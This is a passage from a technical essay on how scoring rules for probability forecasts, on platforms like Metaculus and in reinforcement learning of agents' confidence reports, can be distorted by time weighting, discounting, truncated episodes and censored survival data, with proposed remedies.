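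By 2022 this extra weight was a 50% bonus on the final forecast, applied only if the question closed before it resolved. Without that restriction, a forecaster in the two-week example would also have received the bonus when a "yes" ended the question early. The report from the first two weeks would have been the final forecast after a "yes" but not after a "no", so its weight would have been 2/52 + 1/2 after a "yes" and 2/52 after a "no". That is a ratio of 14, and the best report would have been 61%. With the restriction, a forecaster who updates promptly should report an honest 10%. For one who never updates, the bonus makes the existing problem worse, lowering the best report from 0.4% to 0.3%.

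Metaculus dropped the bonus for questions closing after 30 April 2022, arguing that the change made scoring more consistent and improved incentives over a question's whole life. To keep old and new totals comparable, it multiplied all points by 1.5, which increased the points for questions that resolved early.

In late 2023, Metaculus replaced its points with the Baseline score and the Peer score, which compares a forecaster's logarithmic score with everyone else's. Both are averages over the scheduled period. Each forecaster's share of a tournament's prizes is proportional to the square of their summed Peer scores, so the prize isn't linear in the scores. Metaculus describes this method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

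Good Judgment Open runs on software from Cultivate Labs. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the formula for the software's "Accuracy Score". For each day, the software subtracts the median forecaster's Brier penalty from the user's. It then adds up the differences and divides by the number of days on which the question accepted forecasts. Subtracting the median makes hard questions comparable with easy ones, but it doesn't fix the incentive, because one user has almost no influence on the median.

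Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the problem with IARPA during the tournament, but that the other participants voted against correcting the score. By 2021, it used a proper scoring rule on its in-house platform for "Superforecasters", its most successful forecasters. But it draws them from the top 2% of forecasters on its public site, so the flawed score still affected who joined the platform.

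### Giving later forecasts more weight

Schuler and colleagues question whether every day should count equally. Information usually accumulates, so being wrong the day before the answer arrives is a worse sign than being equally wrong a year before. They propose a *time-weighted Brier score*,

(c₁·b₁ + … + c_T·b_T) / (c₁ + … + c_T),

where b_t is the Brier penalty on day t, c_t is a weight that rises over time, and T is the number of days on which the question accepted forecasts. In the linear version, c_t = t, so day 100 counts a hundred times as much as day 1. They also test weights that grow with the square root of t, weights that jump halfway through, and exponential weights, which put about 63% of the total on the last day.

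Schuler and colleagues also want to stop forecasters from waiting until a question becomes easy. An ordinary average starts with a person's first forecast, so waiting improves it. An earlier remedy gave latecomers the crowd's average penalty for the days they missed, but the crowd's forecasts also improve with time, and latecomers could still benefit from waiting. Schuler and colleagues instead assign a penalty of 0.5 for each missed day on a yes-or-no question. This equals the penalty for a report of 50% on their scale, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". The 2020 note had assigned 2, the worst possible penalty.

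In a simulation, 200 artificial forecasters with known levels of skill forecast ten questions, each lasting 90 days. The time-weighted scores tracked skill more closely than the ordinary average did, and the linear, square-root and halfway versions were the most consistent. This advantage disappeared when skill was unrelated to how late forecasters started. Much of it therefore seems to come from treating late starters as less skilled, which may not be true of a given group.

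Schuler and colleagues then rescored real forecasts from the IARPA tournament, with 414,168 scores from 9,694 people. Penalizing missed days made a large difference, while the rising weights made very little. Regressing the scores on one another gave coefficients of 0.63 to 0.69 between the ordinary average and the alternatives. The coefficient was 0.99 between the linear score and a version with equal weights and the same penalty for missed days. Probability training and teamwork had small benefits under the ordinary average but no detectable benefit under the alternatives. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and meetings may have delayed people's forecasts.

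They recommend the linear version as the default, partly because it most clearly separated teams of superforecasters from everyone else. The coefficient for belonging to such a team was −0.85 under the linear version, −0.78 under equal weights and −0.56 under the ordinary average. This is evidence about how well the score identifies people with a good record, but not about whether it would have encouraged them to report honestly, because they made their forecasts under different rules.

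Schuler and colleagues prove that the time-weighted score is strictly proper. The result holds if T is fixed in advance, as it is in their simulation, where every question lasts 90 days. In the tournament, events could end questions early. If T is the number of days a question actually stayed open, linear weights make the original flaw much worse. In the two-week example, the first 14 days make up the whole score after a "yes" but only 0.16% of it after a "no", because later days count so much more. The best early report for a belief of 10% is then about 99%, compared with 93% under square-root weights and 74% when all days count equally.

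Dividing by the sum of the weights over the *planned* period makes 10% optimal again, provided that the forecaster updates promptly. But with linear weights, a question that resolves "yes" after two weeks gets only 0.16% of its full weight, compared with 3.8% when every day counts equally.

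## Discounting, and payment when the answer arrives

Dividing by the planned length doesn't change when the forecaster receives the score. Metaculus awards its points soon after a question resolves, so if only a "yes" can come early, an impatient forecaster gives more weight to the score they would get for a "yes". Hoga and Lehmann prove that this unequal weighting makes a strictly proper score improper.

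### A best-of-three series

Their example is a best-of-three series between Alice and Bob, in which Alice has won the first match. She can win the series in match 2 or match 3, but Bob can win it only in match 3. A forecaster states the probability that Alice will win the series and receives the score as soon as the series ends. Suppose the forecaster values a reward after match 2 at 1 + r times the same reward after match 3. If p is the believed probability that Alice wins the series, and a is the believed probability that she wins it in match 2, the best report is

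(p + a·r) / (1 + a·r).

This is the best-report formula with a weight of 1 if Alice loses and an average weight of 1 + r·a/p if she wins. An uncertain forecaster's best report equals p only if the forecaster is perfectly patient (r = 0) or Alice can't win early (a = 0).

If the players are equally good, a is 50% and p is 75%. The best report is then 76% for r = 0.1, 80% for r = 0.5 and 83% for r = 1. If the question were whether *Bob* will win, the best report for r = 0.5 would be 20% instead of 25%, because Bob can lose early but can't win early.

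Sometimes either answer can come early. Hoga and Lehmann mention the question of whether a certain person will become a company's next chief executive. The company may appoint that person or someone else at any time. The direction of the distortion then depends on which answer the forecaster expects sooner.

At ordinary interest rates, the distortion is small. In the earlier two-week example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and discounts by 10% a year does best by reporting 10.9%, compared with 74% under an average over the time the question is open. The distortion is large only when the wait is long or the forecaster is very impatient.

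### Forecasts of when something will happen

A forecast of timing gives the probability G(t) that the event will have happened by each date t. The *continuous ranked probability score* adds up a Brier penalty for every date in the planned period. The organizer can pay as soon as the event happens, at time T, because the event will also have happened by every later date, so the organizer can already calculate the remaining penalties.

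Let F(t) be the curve that the forecaster believes, and let the forecaster discount a payment at time T by e^(−rT). Hoga and Lehmann prove that the best curve to report is

G(t) = F(t) · E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)],

where E stands for the expected value. In other words, the forecaster multiplies the believed probability of each date by the discount for that date, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Early dates lose the least, so G(t) is never below F(t). The proof also works for any other discount that never rises with time, and it allows for events that may never happen.

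Suppose a forecaster is sure that an event will happen within τ years and considers every moment equally likely. The best curve is then

G(t) = (1 − e^(−rt)) / (1 − e^(−rτ)).

With τ = 10 and a discount rate of 10% a year, the forecaster should report a 15% chance for the first year instead of 10%, and 62% for the first five years instead of 50%. With a discount rate of 3%, the forecaster should report 54% for the first five years. As the discount rate grows without limit, the best forecast puts all the probability on the earliest possible moment.

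Impatience also inflates the reported probability that the event happens at all. If the forecaster believes the event has a 50% chance of happening in those ten years, the best report at a 10% discount rate is 63%.

### What forecasters on Metaculus did

To see whether people respond to this incentive, Hoga and Lehmann sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus by hand. For 775, the answer could arrive only on a scheduled date (for example, whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election). For 798, a "yes" could come early but a "no" could not (for example, whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term). They set aside 197 questions on which only a "no" could come early, and 235 unclear cases. They also excluded questions with deadlines after August 2024, when they collected the data. Most of those already resolved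 would have been about events that happened surprisingly early.

Nobody can observe what a forecaster believes, so the study looked at calibration. If impatience inflates reports, forecasters should overestimate the probability of events that could happen early, but not of events with a scheduled date. When forecasters reported 25%, scheduled events occurred in 23.2% of cases and events that could happen early occurred in 17.1%.

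However, the two groups of questions also differ in topic. Elections accounted for 25% of the forecasts on scheduled events but 3% of the others, and forecasters may be better at predicting elections. Hoga and Lehmann therefore used 80 topic labels to estimate how likely each question was to belong to its group, and weighted the question's forecasts by one divided by that probability. This gives more weight to scheduled events on topics where most events are unscheduled.

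The groups may also attract different people, so the analysis compared each forecaster with themselves. It included 202 forecasters who had each made at least 80 forecasts, on at least 40 questions, in both groups. For each person, it fitted one straight line relating reports to observed frequencies for scheduled events and another for events that could happen early. The line for events that could happen early was flatter by 0.129 on average, with a standard error of 0.012. Without the topic weights, the difference was 0.131, so the mix of topics explains almost none of the difference.

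The table gives the average reports that their coefficients imply.

| True frequency | Report on scheduled events | Report on events that could happen early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 52% | 58% |
| 70% | 70% | 79% |
| 90% | 89% | 100% |

The gap remained when they kept only each person's first forecast on a question, or only the last. At a true frequency of 70%, the coefficients imply a gap of about 8 points for first forecasts and 6 points for last ones. That fits the theory, since people who forecast earlier wait longer for the answer. Metaculus's practice of dividing by the planned period can't explain the gap, because it pushes people who rarely update to report probabilities that are too low.

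### Impatience or mistaken beliefs?

Forecasters may also report high numbers because they believe them. Someone who expects wars to start or technologies to arrive sooner than they do would produce the same pattern without responding to any incentive. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that their data can't fully separate the two explanations, but think impatience is more likely.

Hoga and Lehmann's main argument uses the 197 questions on which only a "no" could come early, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Impatience should make reports on these questions too low, and on average they were, though the pattern was less clear than in the main comparison. Most of the questions were about sports and other competitions, and there were too few for the full analysis. Hoga and Lehmann find it implausible that a cognitive bias would push reports in one direction when only a "yes" can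 come early and in the other when only a "no" can.

This counts against a general tendency to overestimate whatever a question asks about. But people might also expect questions to be settled sooner than they are, and that bias would reverse as well. Someone who overestimates the chance that Germany will be knocked out early will underestimate the chance that it wins the cup.

Modest discounting also can't explain a gap this large. To move the best report from 70% to 79%, the score after a "yes" must weigh 1.6 times as much as the score after a "no". The median forecast horizon was 118 days. Even if a "yes" always brought the points 118 days sooner than a "no", points would have to lose about three quarters of their value over a year to produce that weighting.

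Impatience also doesn't fit the shape of the gap well. It should have little effect on reports near 100%, where there is hardly any room to exaggerate, yet the gap is widest there. Even when forecasters were almost certain, events that could happen early occurred no more than 90% of the time. A forecaster who believes 90% would do best by reporting 99% only if a "yes" weighed eleven times as much as a "no". Some of the error therefore probably reflects what forecasters sincerely believed.

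Hoga and Lehmann suspect that their study understates how strongly fully self-interested forecasters would respond to the incentives, because people like to be honest and may not understand the scoring. They call for a controlled experiment. Such an experiment could also measure the discount rate by giving some forecasters their points when a question resolves and others, answering the same questions, their points on a fixed date. Sincere errors would affect both groups equally.

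### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning algorithm can multiply a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, for every step that the agent waits for it. The designer chooses γ, so nobody has to guess how impatient the agent is. Suppose the agent with at most 50 steps believes that success and failure are equally likely. It makes one report and receives its score when the attempt ends, which is at step 10 if it succeeds and step 50 if it fails. The score after a success therefore has 1/γ⁴⁰ times the weight of the score after a failure.

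| Discount factor per step | Weight of a success relative to a failure | Best report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 7.8 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 68 | 99% |

The best report is the same at each of the first ten steps, because a failure takes 40 steps longer than a success. If failures instead ended at step 10 and successes at step 50, the best report with a discount factor of 0.95 would be 11%.

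The same discount factor doesn't distort the best report if the code records each score at the step where the agent made the report. The code can do this after the attempt ends, once the outcome is known. The score for a report at step 3 is then discounted by γ³ whether the attempt succeeds or fails, so the best report is 50% even with γ = 0.95. If the code instead adds up the scores and delivers the total at the last step, the discount depends on when the attempt ended, and the best report goes back up to 89%. A programmer could easily regard this choice as a minor bookkeeping detail.

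Most developers of language models avoid the problem. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to 1, so a reward at the end is worth the same however long the response is. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains a model to write and revise code for graphics processors over up to three turns, also uses 1 by default.

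There are exceptions, particularly for agents. GiGPO, a method for training agents over many turns, has a default discount factor of 0.95 per turn. *ProCredit* (2026) tests this value on tasks in which an agent operates several simulated apps. Raising the factor from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of completed tasks by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The lower factor acted as a "length tax" that taught the models to take fewer turns, including on harder tasks that needed more. These experiments didn't involve confidence reports, but they give developers another reason to avoid a discount factor that would distort such reports.

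Other developers use discounting because it shortens the work. In *GEM* (2025), a model trained with smaller discount factors learned to find a hidden number between 1 and 50 in close to the fewest possible guesses. *SHAPE* (2026) lowers the factor from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment of reasoning gets longer, and proves that correct solutions still earn more than incorrect ones. That guarantee wouldn't extend to the incentive to report an honest confidence value.

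*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) discounts the reward for a correct answer according to the number of reasoning tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time. On grade-school mathematics problems, this cut one model's average response from 218 to 170 tokens and left its accuracy at 91%.

If a developer applied the same discount to a confidence score, the effect would depend on when the model states its confidence. After the reasoning, the number of tokens is already fixed, whether the answer turns out right or wrong, so honesty is still optimal. Honesty is not optimal if the model states its confidence before reasoning. For example, if wrong answers take 1,000 more tokens than right ones, a discount factor of 0.999 per token means that a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by reporting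 73%. Ayoub and colleagues leave their formatting reward undiscounted, and a developer could do the same with a confidence score. But they note that popular software libraries discount every part of the reward, so the developer would have to add this exception deliberately.

### Paying more, later or at once

Human impatience has no setting that a designer can change. Hoga and Lehmann consider four remedies and find drawbacks in all of them.

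The organizer could cancel the discount by multiplying the reward by e^(rT), but this requires knowing r, which differs between people. If the organizer compensates for a rate of 5% a year, a forecaster who discounts at 10% still has an incentive to exaggerate the chance of an early event, and one who discounts at 2% has an incentive to understate it. In reinforcement learning, the designer knows the discount factor exactly, but setting it to 1 for the confidence score is simpler than compensating for it.

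Hoga and Lehmann prefer to pay on a fixed date, even if the event has already happened. The discount is then the same under both answers. To learn about timing, an organizer can ask about several dates and pay for each answer on its own date. If the date is far away, though, forecasters may not care about the reward. An organizer also can't delay informal rewards, since a commentator who predicts a crash will get the credit as soon as it happens. For the 50-step agent, the equivalent is delivering every score at step 50. With a discount factor of 0.95, that reduces the score to 8% of its original size, so the designer may need to scale it up so that it isn't negligible next to other rewards.

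Removing all rewards would eliminate the incentive to misreport, but also the incentive to do careful research. It may not be possible, since the forecasters on Metaculus competed mostly for reputation rather than money.

The fourth remedy is to correct the forecasts afterwards. If an event could happen early, a reader could use the Metaculus averages to lower a report of 79% to 70%. But these averages may not suit a particular forecaster or question. As with the fast and slow successes in the discussion of Levinstein's objection, the right correction depends on how soon the forecaster expected the event, which a reader can't tell from the report.

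Another option is to pay forecasters before anyone knows the answer. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) scores a report q against a *proxy* z, which is another estimate of the same probability, such as one based on a crowd's forecasts. The score is 1 − (q − z)². If the forecaster expects the proxy to average m, the expected penalty is (q − m)² plus the proxy's variance, so the best report is m. Honest reporting is optimal if m equals the forecaster's belief, so the proxy can be noisy as long as it is unbiased.

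A crowd rarely provides a perfectly unbiased proxy. The proxy Witkowski and colleagues test, the crowd's extremized average, turns 70% into 84%. A forecaster who believes 70% and expects the crowd's average to be close to 70% does best by reporting 84%, though the researchers think few forecasters would know the bias well enough to exploit it. The crowd can also settle on a dishonest answer. If everyone else reports 100%, the proxy is 100% too, and a forecaster who honestly reports 70% loses points.

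They tested how well the proxy identifies good forecasters, using data from the Good Judgment Project. With 30 questions, they estimate that it picked the better of two forecasters 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on the actual outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than the outcome-based scores, probably because scores based on so few yes-or-no outcomes depend heavily on luck. The forecasters weren't paid according to the proxy, so we can't tell from this test how they would have responded to that incentive.

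### Making late reports count for less

*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) uses a discount that depends only on the date of the report, in order to discourage experts from withholding information in prediction markets. In these markets, each trader replaces the public forecast with a new one. Once the outcome is available, the trader receives the new forecast's score minus the score of the forecast it replaced. With a proper score, honesty is optimal for a trader who acts only once, but a trader who acts twice may gain by withholding information the first time.

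In Ban's example, an expert gets a clue about an unknown number on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and the public gets one on Monday. Each clue is too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. Anyone who sees one high clue and one low clue can average them to find the exact number. If the expert reveals the Sunday clue, there is a 50% chance that the public will find the number on Monday, leaving the expert with nothing to add. If the expert keeps it secret, the public can't find the number on Monday, and the expert has a 75% chance of knowing it on Tuesday, after seeing three clues. Under the logarithmic score, keeping the clue secret gives the expert a higher expected reward.

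Ban multiplies the score of a forecast made at time t by a factor k(t) that falls over time. If the old forecast dates from time s, the trader receives

k(t)·S(new forecast) − k(s)·S(old forecast).

The trader knows k(t) when making the forecast and can't affect the amount subtracted, so each score remains proper. Waiting now has a disadvantage, and if k falls steeply enough and the other traders are honest, the best strategy is usually to reveal information honestly and at once.

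How steep the fall must be depends on how the experts' information is related. Take two equally accurate experts with normally distributed errors and no shared starting forecast, one of whom speaks both before and after the other. Under the logarithmic score, Ban's condition simplifies to

k(first report) / k(second report) ≥ 1 / (2(1 + ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. No decline is necessary if ρ is −0.5 or higher. At −0.8, the errors largely cancel when someone combines the two forecasts, so waiting for the other expert is more tempting, and the first report must count 2.5 times as much as the second. Ban's guarantee doesn't cover cases like the Sunday example, in which the clues can reveal the number exactly.

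The sign of the score matters here, although adding a constant to the score doesn't change the best single report. Suppose the public forecast is 50%, a trader believes 60%, and k has fallen from 1 to 0.9. If the score is 1 − (q − Y)², the trader expects to receive 0.9 × 0.76 for the new forecast and pay 0.75 for the old one, an expected loss of 0.066, so the trader would rather stay silent. If the score is −(q − Y)², the trader's expected gain is −0.9 × 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.034. Ban therefore requires scores that are never positive.

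As a side effect, a trader who has no new information and repeats the 50% forecast expects to gain 0.025, because the same penalty now counts for less. Ban accepts this unearned gain, which is limited. Deducting it would mean multiplying the old and new scores by the same factor, as in an earlier proposal that reduces bluffing without preventing it.

Ban suggests lowering k with each new prediction rather than each day. Traders have the most to gain from bluffing just after important news, when they all have similar information and rush to update their forecasts, so k would fall fastest when the incentive to bluff is strongest. This doesn't correct for a trader's impatience, because k depends on when the trader reports, not on when the answer arrives. But in Ban's main example, forecasts of company earnings, the announcement date is fixed well in advance, so impatience doesn't favour either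 high or low forecasts.

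## Episodes cut off before the outcome is known

A heavily discounted score still counts for something. But if a time limit stops an attempt before anyone knows its outcome, the developer may have nothing to score. Suppose an agent believes it has a 50% chance of success. Every successful attempt finishes within the limit, but 60% of failing attempts are still running when the limit stops them, and the developer drops these *truncated* attempts from training. Out of 1,000 attempts, 500 successes and 200 failures remain. A report therefore has weight 1 if the attempt succeeds and an average weight of 0.4 if it fails, so the best report is

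0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5·0.4),

or about 71%.

A calibration check on the same data wouldn't reveal the problem, because 71% of the remaining attempts did succeed. Late in an attempt, the agent may be able to predict that it will still be running at the limit. The developer will drop such attempts, so the agent has no incentive to report any particular probability in them, even though they are the ones in which an operator most needs a warning.

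Collections of forecasting questions can have the same gap. In the earlier example, a question resolves "yes" after two weeks or "no" after a year, so someone who collects resolved questions of this kind after three months will find only "yes" answers. Hoga and Lehmann left out questions with late deadlines for this reason.

### What each treatment elicits

Developers commonly drop episodes that are cut off. The training algorithm in *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, ignores attempts that exceed a limit on turns or length, or that end without an answer. Dropping episodes elicits the probability of success *given that the developer will see the outcome*. This matches the agent's belief about its chance of success only if successes and failures are equally likely to be truncated.

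The developer can instead count truncated attempts as failures. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) describes an agent that receives a reward of −1 if it reaches the turn limit without submitting an answer. In the example, scoring the agent's confidence this way makes 50% the best report again, since all the truncated attempts would have failed. But if 60 of the 300 truncated attempts would have succeeded with more time, the agent's belief in eventual success is 56% and its best report is still 50%, because the reward elicits the probability of success within the limit.

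A developer who wants that probability should ask for it by defining the outcome as "success within the planned horizon". The scores stay the same, but 50% is now the honest answer, and readers know what it means. This definition requires the developer to fix a limit in advance, and it doesn't settle what to do when a server crashes at step 20, since nobody knows whether the agent would have finished by step 50.

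In its data on a leaderboard of coding agents, the research group Epoch AI counts timeouts as failures and excludes infrastructure errors. Excluding crashes can distort confidence reports unless crashes are equally likely to hit attempts that would have succeeded and attempts that would have failed. Longer attempts have more time to crash. For the 50-step agent, which succeeds at step 10 or fails at step 50, a 1% risk of a crash at each step makes 60% the best report, just as a discount factor of 0.99 does.

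Another approach is to estimate a truncated attempt's chance of success, v, and score the report against v. Since 30% of all attempts are truncated, the best report is 0.5 + 0.3v. With the correct value, v = 0, this is 50%. If the developer sets v to the success rate among completed attempts, 71%, the best report is also 71%. It is 71% again if v is the agent's own last report and the penalty is (q − v)², because the agent can repeat one number throughout and receive no penalty on truncated attempts.

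Reinforcement learning researchers have long filled in estimates of this kind for another purpose. A simulated robot that is learning to walk has no natural stopping point, so a time limit is set to keep episodes manageable. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Pardo and colleagues, treats the last state as if the episode continued, and adds the estimated value of the rewards that would have followed. In a grid world with two goals, an agent trained this way learned always to head for the more rewarding one, while an agent trained with the standard method did not. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements on walking tasks, especially those in which the robot often reaches the limit. The robot visits similar states early in other episodes, and the rewards that follow there correct the estimate. No such correction is possible when the estimate is of what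 would have happened after step 50 and every attempt that gets that far is stopped there.

The last treatment weights each completed attempt by one divided by its chance of being completed. A failure has a 40% chance of being completed, so each completed failure gets a weight of 2.5, which raises the expected weight of failures to 1 and makes 50% the best report. But the developer would have to know that 60% of failures are truncated, and can't learn this from the data. With 500 successes, 200 failures and 300 unknown outcomes, the true success rate could be anything from 50% to 80%.

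Such bounds are sometimes enough to compare two models. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trains a model using the relative rewards of several attempts at the same task. GRPO led to longer answers, which hit the length limit more often. Even when the researchers counted all of GRPO's truncated answers as wrong and all of the other method's as right, GRPO was ahead by 6 to 8 percentage points. They drew no conclusion on a second set of problems, where the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers.

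### Running a random sample to the end

The developer can obtain the missing information by letting some truncated attempts continue. Suppose they pick a random 20% of them, run these to the end, and give each a weight of 5, the inverse of its chance of being picked. The expected weight of a failure is then

0.4 + 0.6·0.2·5 = 1,

the same as for a success, so the best report is 50%. Of the 300 truncated attempts, about 60 continue, and each stands for five. If the developer forgets to apply the weight, the best report is 500/760, or 66%.

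The table compares the treatments in the original example and in the variation where a fifth of the truncated attempts would have succeeded with more time.

| Treatment of truncated attempts | Best report if none would have succeeded | Best report if a fifth would have succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop them | 71% | 71% |
| Count them as failures | 50% | 50% |
| Fill in an estimate of 20% | 56% | 56% |
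| Drop them and weight completed failures by 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Run a random 20% to the end, with weight 5 | 50% | 56% |
| *Belief in eventual success* | *50%* | *56%* |

Only the random sample gives the right answer in both columns. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the truncated attempts, because the only probability in the formula is one that the developer chose. The choice has to be random, though. Continuing the most promising attempts would make successes count too much. (If the agent's report influenced whether an attempt stopped, it would also influence its own weight, which is a separate problem.)

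In this example, 6% of all attempts run past the limit. A smaller sample reduces that number but makes training noisier. Over 1,000 attempts, the failures should have a total weight of 500. If the developer decides independently whether to sample each of the 300 truncated attempts, the standard deviation of that total is about 35 with a 20% sample. With a 5% sample, each sampled attempt needs a weight of 20, and the standard deviation rises to about 75. Some attempts would never end on their own, so the developer needs a second, longer limit for them, and the report then gives the probability of success within that limit.

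*ESPO* (2026), a training method that cuts responses short to save computation, includes a similar check. The researchers let responses run past the method's stopping point to see how many correct answers it would have cut off, and excluded the extra text from training. They used the full responses to measure the error, whereas the random sample is used to correct the reward.

### A fixed limit in survival analysis

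Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. A patient who is still alive when the study closes is *right-censored*, meaning the researchers know only that death comes after that date. Dropping the patient from the analysis would discard this information.

In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) consider the simplest case, in which every forecast has the same time limit. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where a flood model predicts river heights seven days ahead. In more than 81% of the cases they examined, the river didn't reach even the minor flood level within that time.

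They simulate 10,000 products that last six months on average to show what goes wrong if an evaluator drops episodes that are cut off. One forecaster knows most of what determines each product's lifetime and forecasts the rest correctly. A pessimist has the same information but expects the unknown part to take half as long as it really does. When the evaluator counted only the products that failed within four months, about 21% of the total, the pessimist had the lower average penalty, 0.237 compared with 0.315. Under this scoring, a forecaster does best by describing only the products that will fail within four months.

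The repair is to cut off the score at the limit and keep every case. The continuous ranked probability score then adds up the Brier penalties only for dates s before the limit τ:

∫₀^τ (1[T ≤ s] − F(s))² ds,

where T is the time of the event and F(s) is the reported probability that it will have happened by s. For each of these dates, the evaluator knows whether the event has happened, even if the product is still working at τ. The repaired logarithmic score is the log of the reported density at T if the event happens before the limit, and ln(1 − F(τ)) if it doesn't. With a limit of six months, both scores ranked the well-informed forecaster ahead of the pessimist.

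Taggart and colleagues call these scores *strictly locally proper*. To get the best expected score, a forecaster must be honest about what happens up to the limit, but forecasts for later times don't affect the score. The limit can also affect which of two imperfect forecasters scores better. An optimist with good information had a lower penalty than an honest forecaster with less information when the limit was six months, but a higher one when it was twelve.

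People often want a single number instead of a whole curve. An evaluator can elicit the median time, or any other percentile, by treating every value beyond the limit as equal to the limit. But no score can elicit the *expected* time. Suppose the limit is 50 steps, and an agent has a 90% chance of finishing at step 10. If it would otherwise finish at step 60, the expected time is 15 steps. If it would otherwise finish at step 260, the expected time is 35 steps, though the median is still 10. Both averages are below the limit, but in both cases the evaluator sees only that the agent finishes at step 10 or is still running at step 50. A score based on these observations can't make 15 the best report in the first case and 35 in the second. Taggart and colleagues prove the general result with pairs of distributions that, like these, agree up to the limit and differ after it.

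### Limits that differ from case to case

In medical studies, patients join at different dates and some move away, so follow-up lasts longer for some than for others. The standard remedy comes from Graf et al. (1999), in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*. Let G(t) be the chance that follow-up lasts beyond time t, and let q be the reported probability that the patient will die by time τ. The penalty is

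- (1 − q)²/G(t) if the patient dies at a time t up to τ,
- q²/G(τ) if the patient is still alive and in the study at τ,
- zero if the patient leaves before τ.

Suppose 20% of patients die in the first year, 20% die in the second, and 60% live longer. A study follows everyone for one year but only a random half for two. The honest probability of death within two years is 40%. Dropping the patients with unknown outcomes makes 50% the best-scoring report, because the data include every first-year death but only half of the patients who live longer than two years. Counting those with unknown outcomes as alive makes it 30%. The weighted score gives first-year deaths a weight of 1 and all other known outcomes a weight of 2, which makes 40% the best-scoring report. The *integrated Brier score* averages this weighted score over many values of τ.

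Whether these scores are proper depends on who leaves the study. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the weighted Brier score is proper if the weights are exact and the length of follow-up does not depend on the patient's characteristics. If sicker patients tend to leave earlier, one set of weights for everyone is wrong. In one of the paper's simulations, a false forecast received a lower penalty (0.204) than the true one (0.220). An evaluator can estimate separate weights for each kind of patient, but then needs a second model of who leaves and has to judge whether that model is accurate.

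The logarithmic score avoids this problem because it has no weights. It is the log density at the time of death or, if the death was not observed, the log probability of surviving past the time the patient was last seen. Rindt and colleagues prove that it is proper if follow-up is independent of survival time among patients with the same characteristics. They also show that the *survival-CRPS*, which an earlier paper had presented as proper, is not proper. The survival-CRPS penalizes probability placed after the end of follow-up if the patient died earlier, but never rewards it if the patient was still alive. When follow-up has a fixed limit, the best forecast therefore assigns probability 1 to death by that limit.

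Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, warn that the weighted Brier score can be biased even with exact weights, if some people neither have the event nor leave the study. If S is the true probability of surviving beyond τ, and a share ε of people belong to this group, the best survival probability to report is

(S − ε/G(τ)) / (1 − ε/G(τ)).

The agent example fits this formula if the event is success. The true chance of never succeeding is 50%, 30% of attempts are truncated, and G is 1. The best report is a 29% chance of never succeeding, or 71% for success. This is the same as when the developer drops the truncated attempts, because the calculation leaves out people who have neither an event nor a date of leaving. Zobolas and colleagues expect this bias in studies with a fixed closing date. But if the researchers record everyone still in the study as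 censored on that date, those people stay in the average, and the score is proper for any earlier τ.

Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, also fills in missing outcomes with estimates. A patient who left at time c is scored as a mixture of two outcomes, death by τ and survival past τ. The weight on death is the probability of dying by τ, given survival to c. Yanagisawa proves that the Brier, logarithmic and other scores remain proper with this change if the weights come from the true distribution. Because the forecaster is still trying to find that distribution, the algorithm starts with a guess, trains a model, recalculates the weights from the model and repeats. On three medical datasets, the logarithmic and Brier versions worked best, probably because most of their weights are close to 0 or 1, so errors in the estimates matter less. For comparing finished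 models, Yanagisawa recommends only a simplified logarithmic score that doesn't need the estimates.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, use weights that don't depend on the forecast. They cut off the forecast at the same point as the observation, then apply an ordinary proper score. If a patient died, the date when follow-up would have ended is unknown, so they average the score over the possible dates. This reproduces the logarithmic score and, up to a constant factor, the weighted Brier score, and yields a corrected version of the survival-CRPS. In their simulations, the new scores always ranked the true forecast first, while scores with weights taken from the forecast sometimes ranked a wrong one first. The guarantee again requires follow-up to be independent of survival time, given what the evaluator knows about the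 patient.

Using the same step limit for every attempt satisfies this condition. A developer who stops attempts because they look hopeless violates it, unless the weights account for everything that influenced the decision to stop.

### Report dates chosen by looking back

A related error occurs when someone builds a test or training set from resolved questions and spreads the model's forecast dates evenly between each question's opening and its resolution. The dates then contain information about the answer.

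In the two-week example, a model that forecasts halfway through the time each question is open will forecast after one week if the answer is "yes" and after 26 weeks if it is "no". A model that has learned this pattern reports 100% whenever it has to forecast in week 1.

Choosing a random day from the question's life is less extreme but still wrong because, like averaging over the time a question stayed open, it gives each day of a short question more weight. As a result, 74% of the forecasts that fall in the first two weeks belong to questions that resolve "yes", and a model that honestly reports 10% would look badly underconfident.

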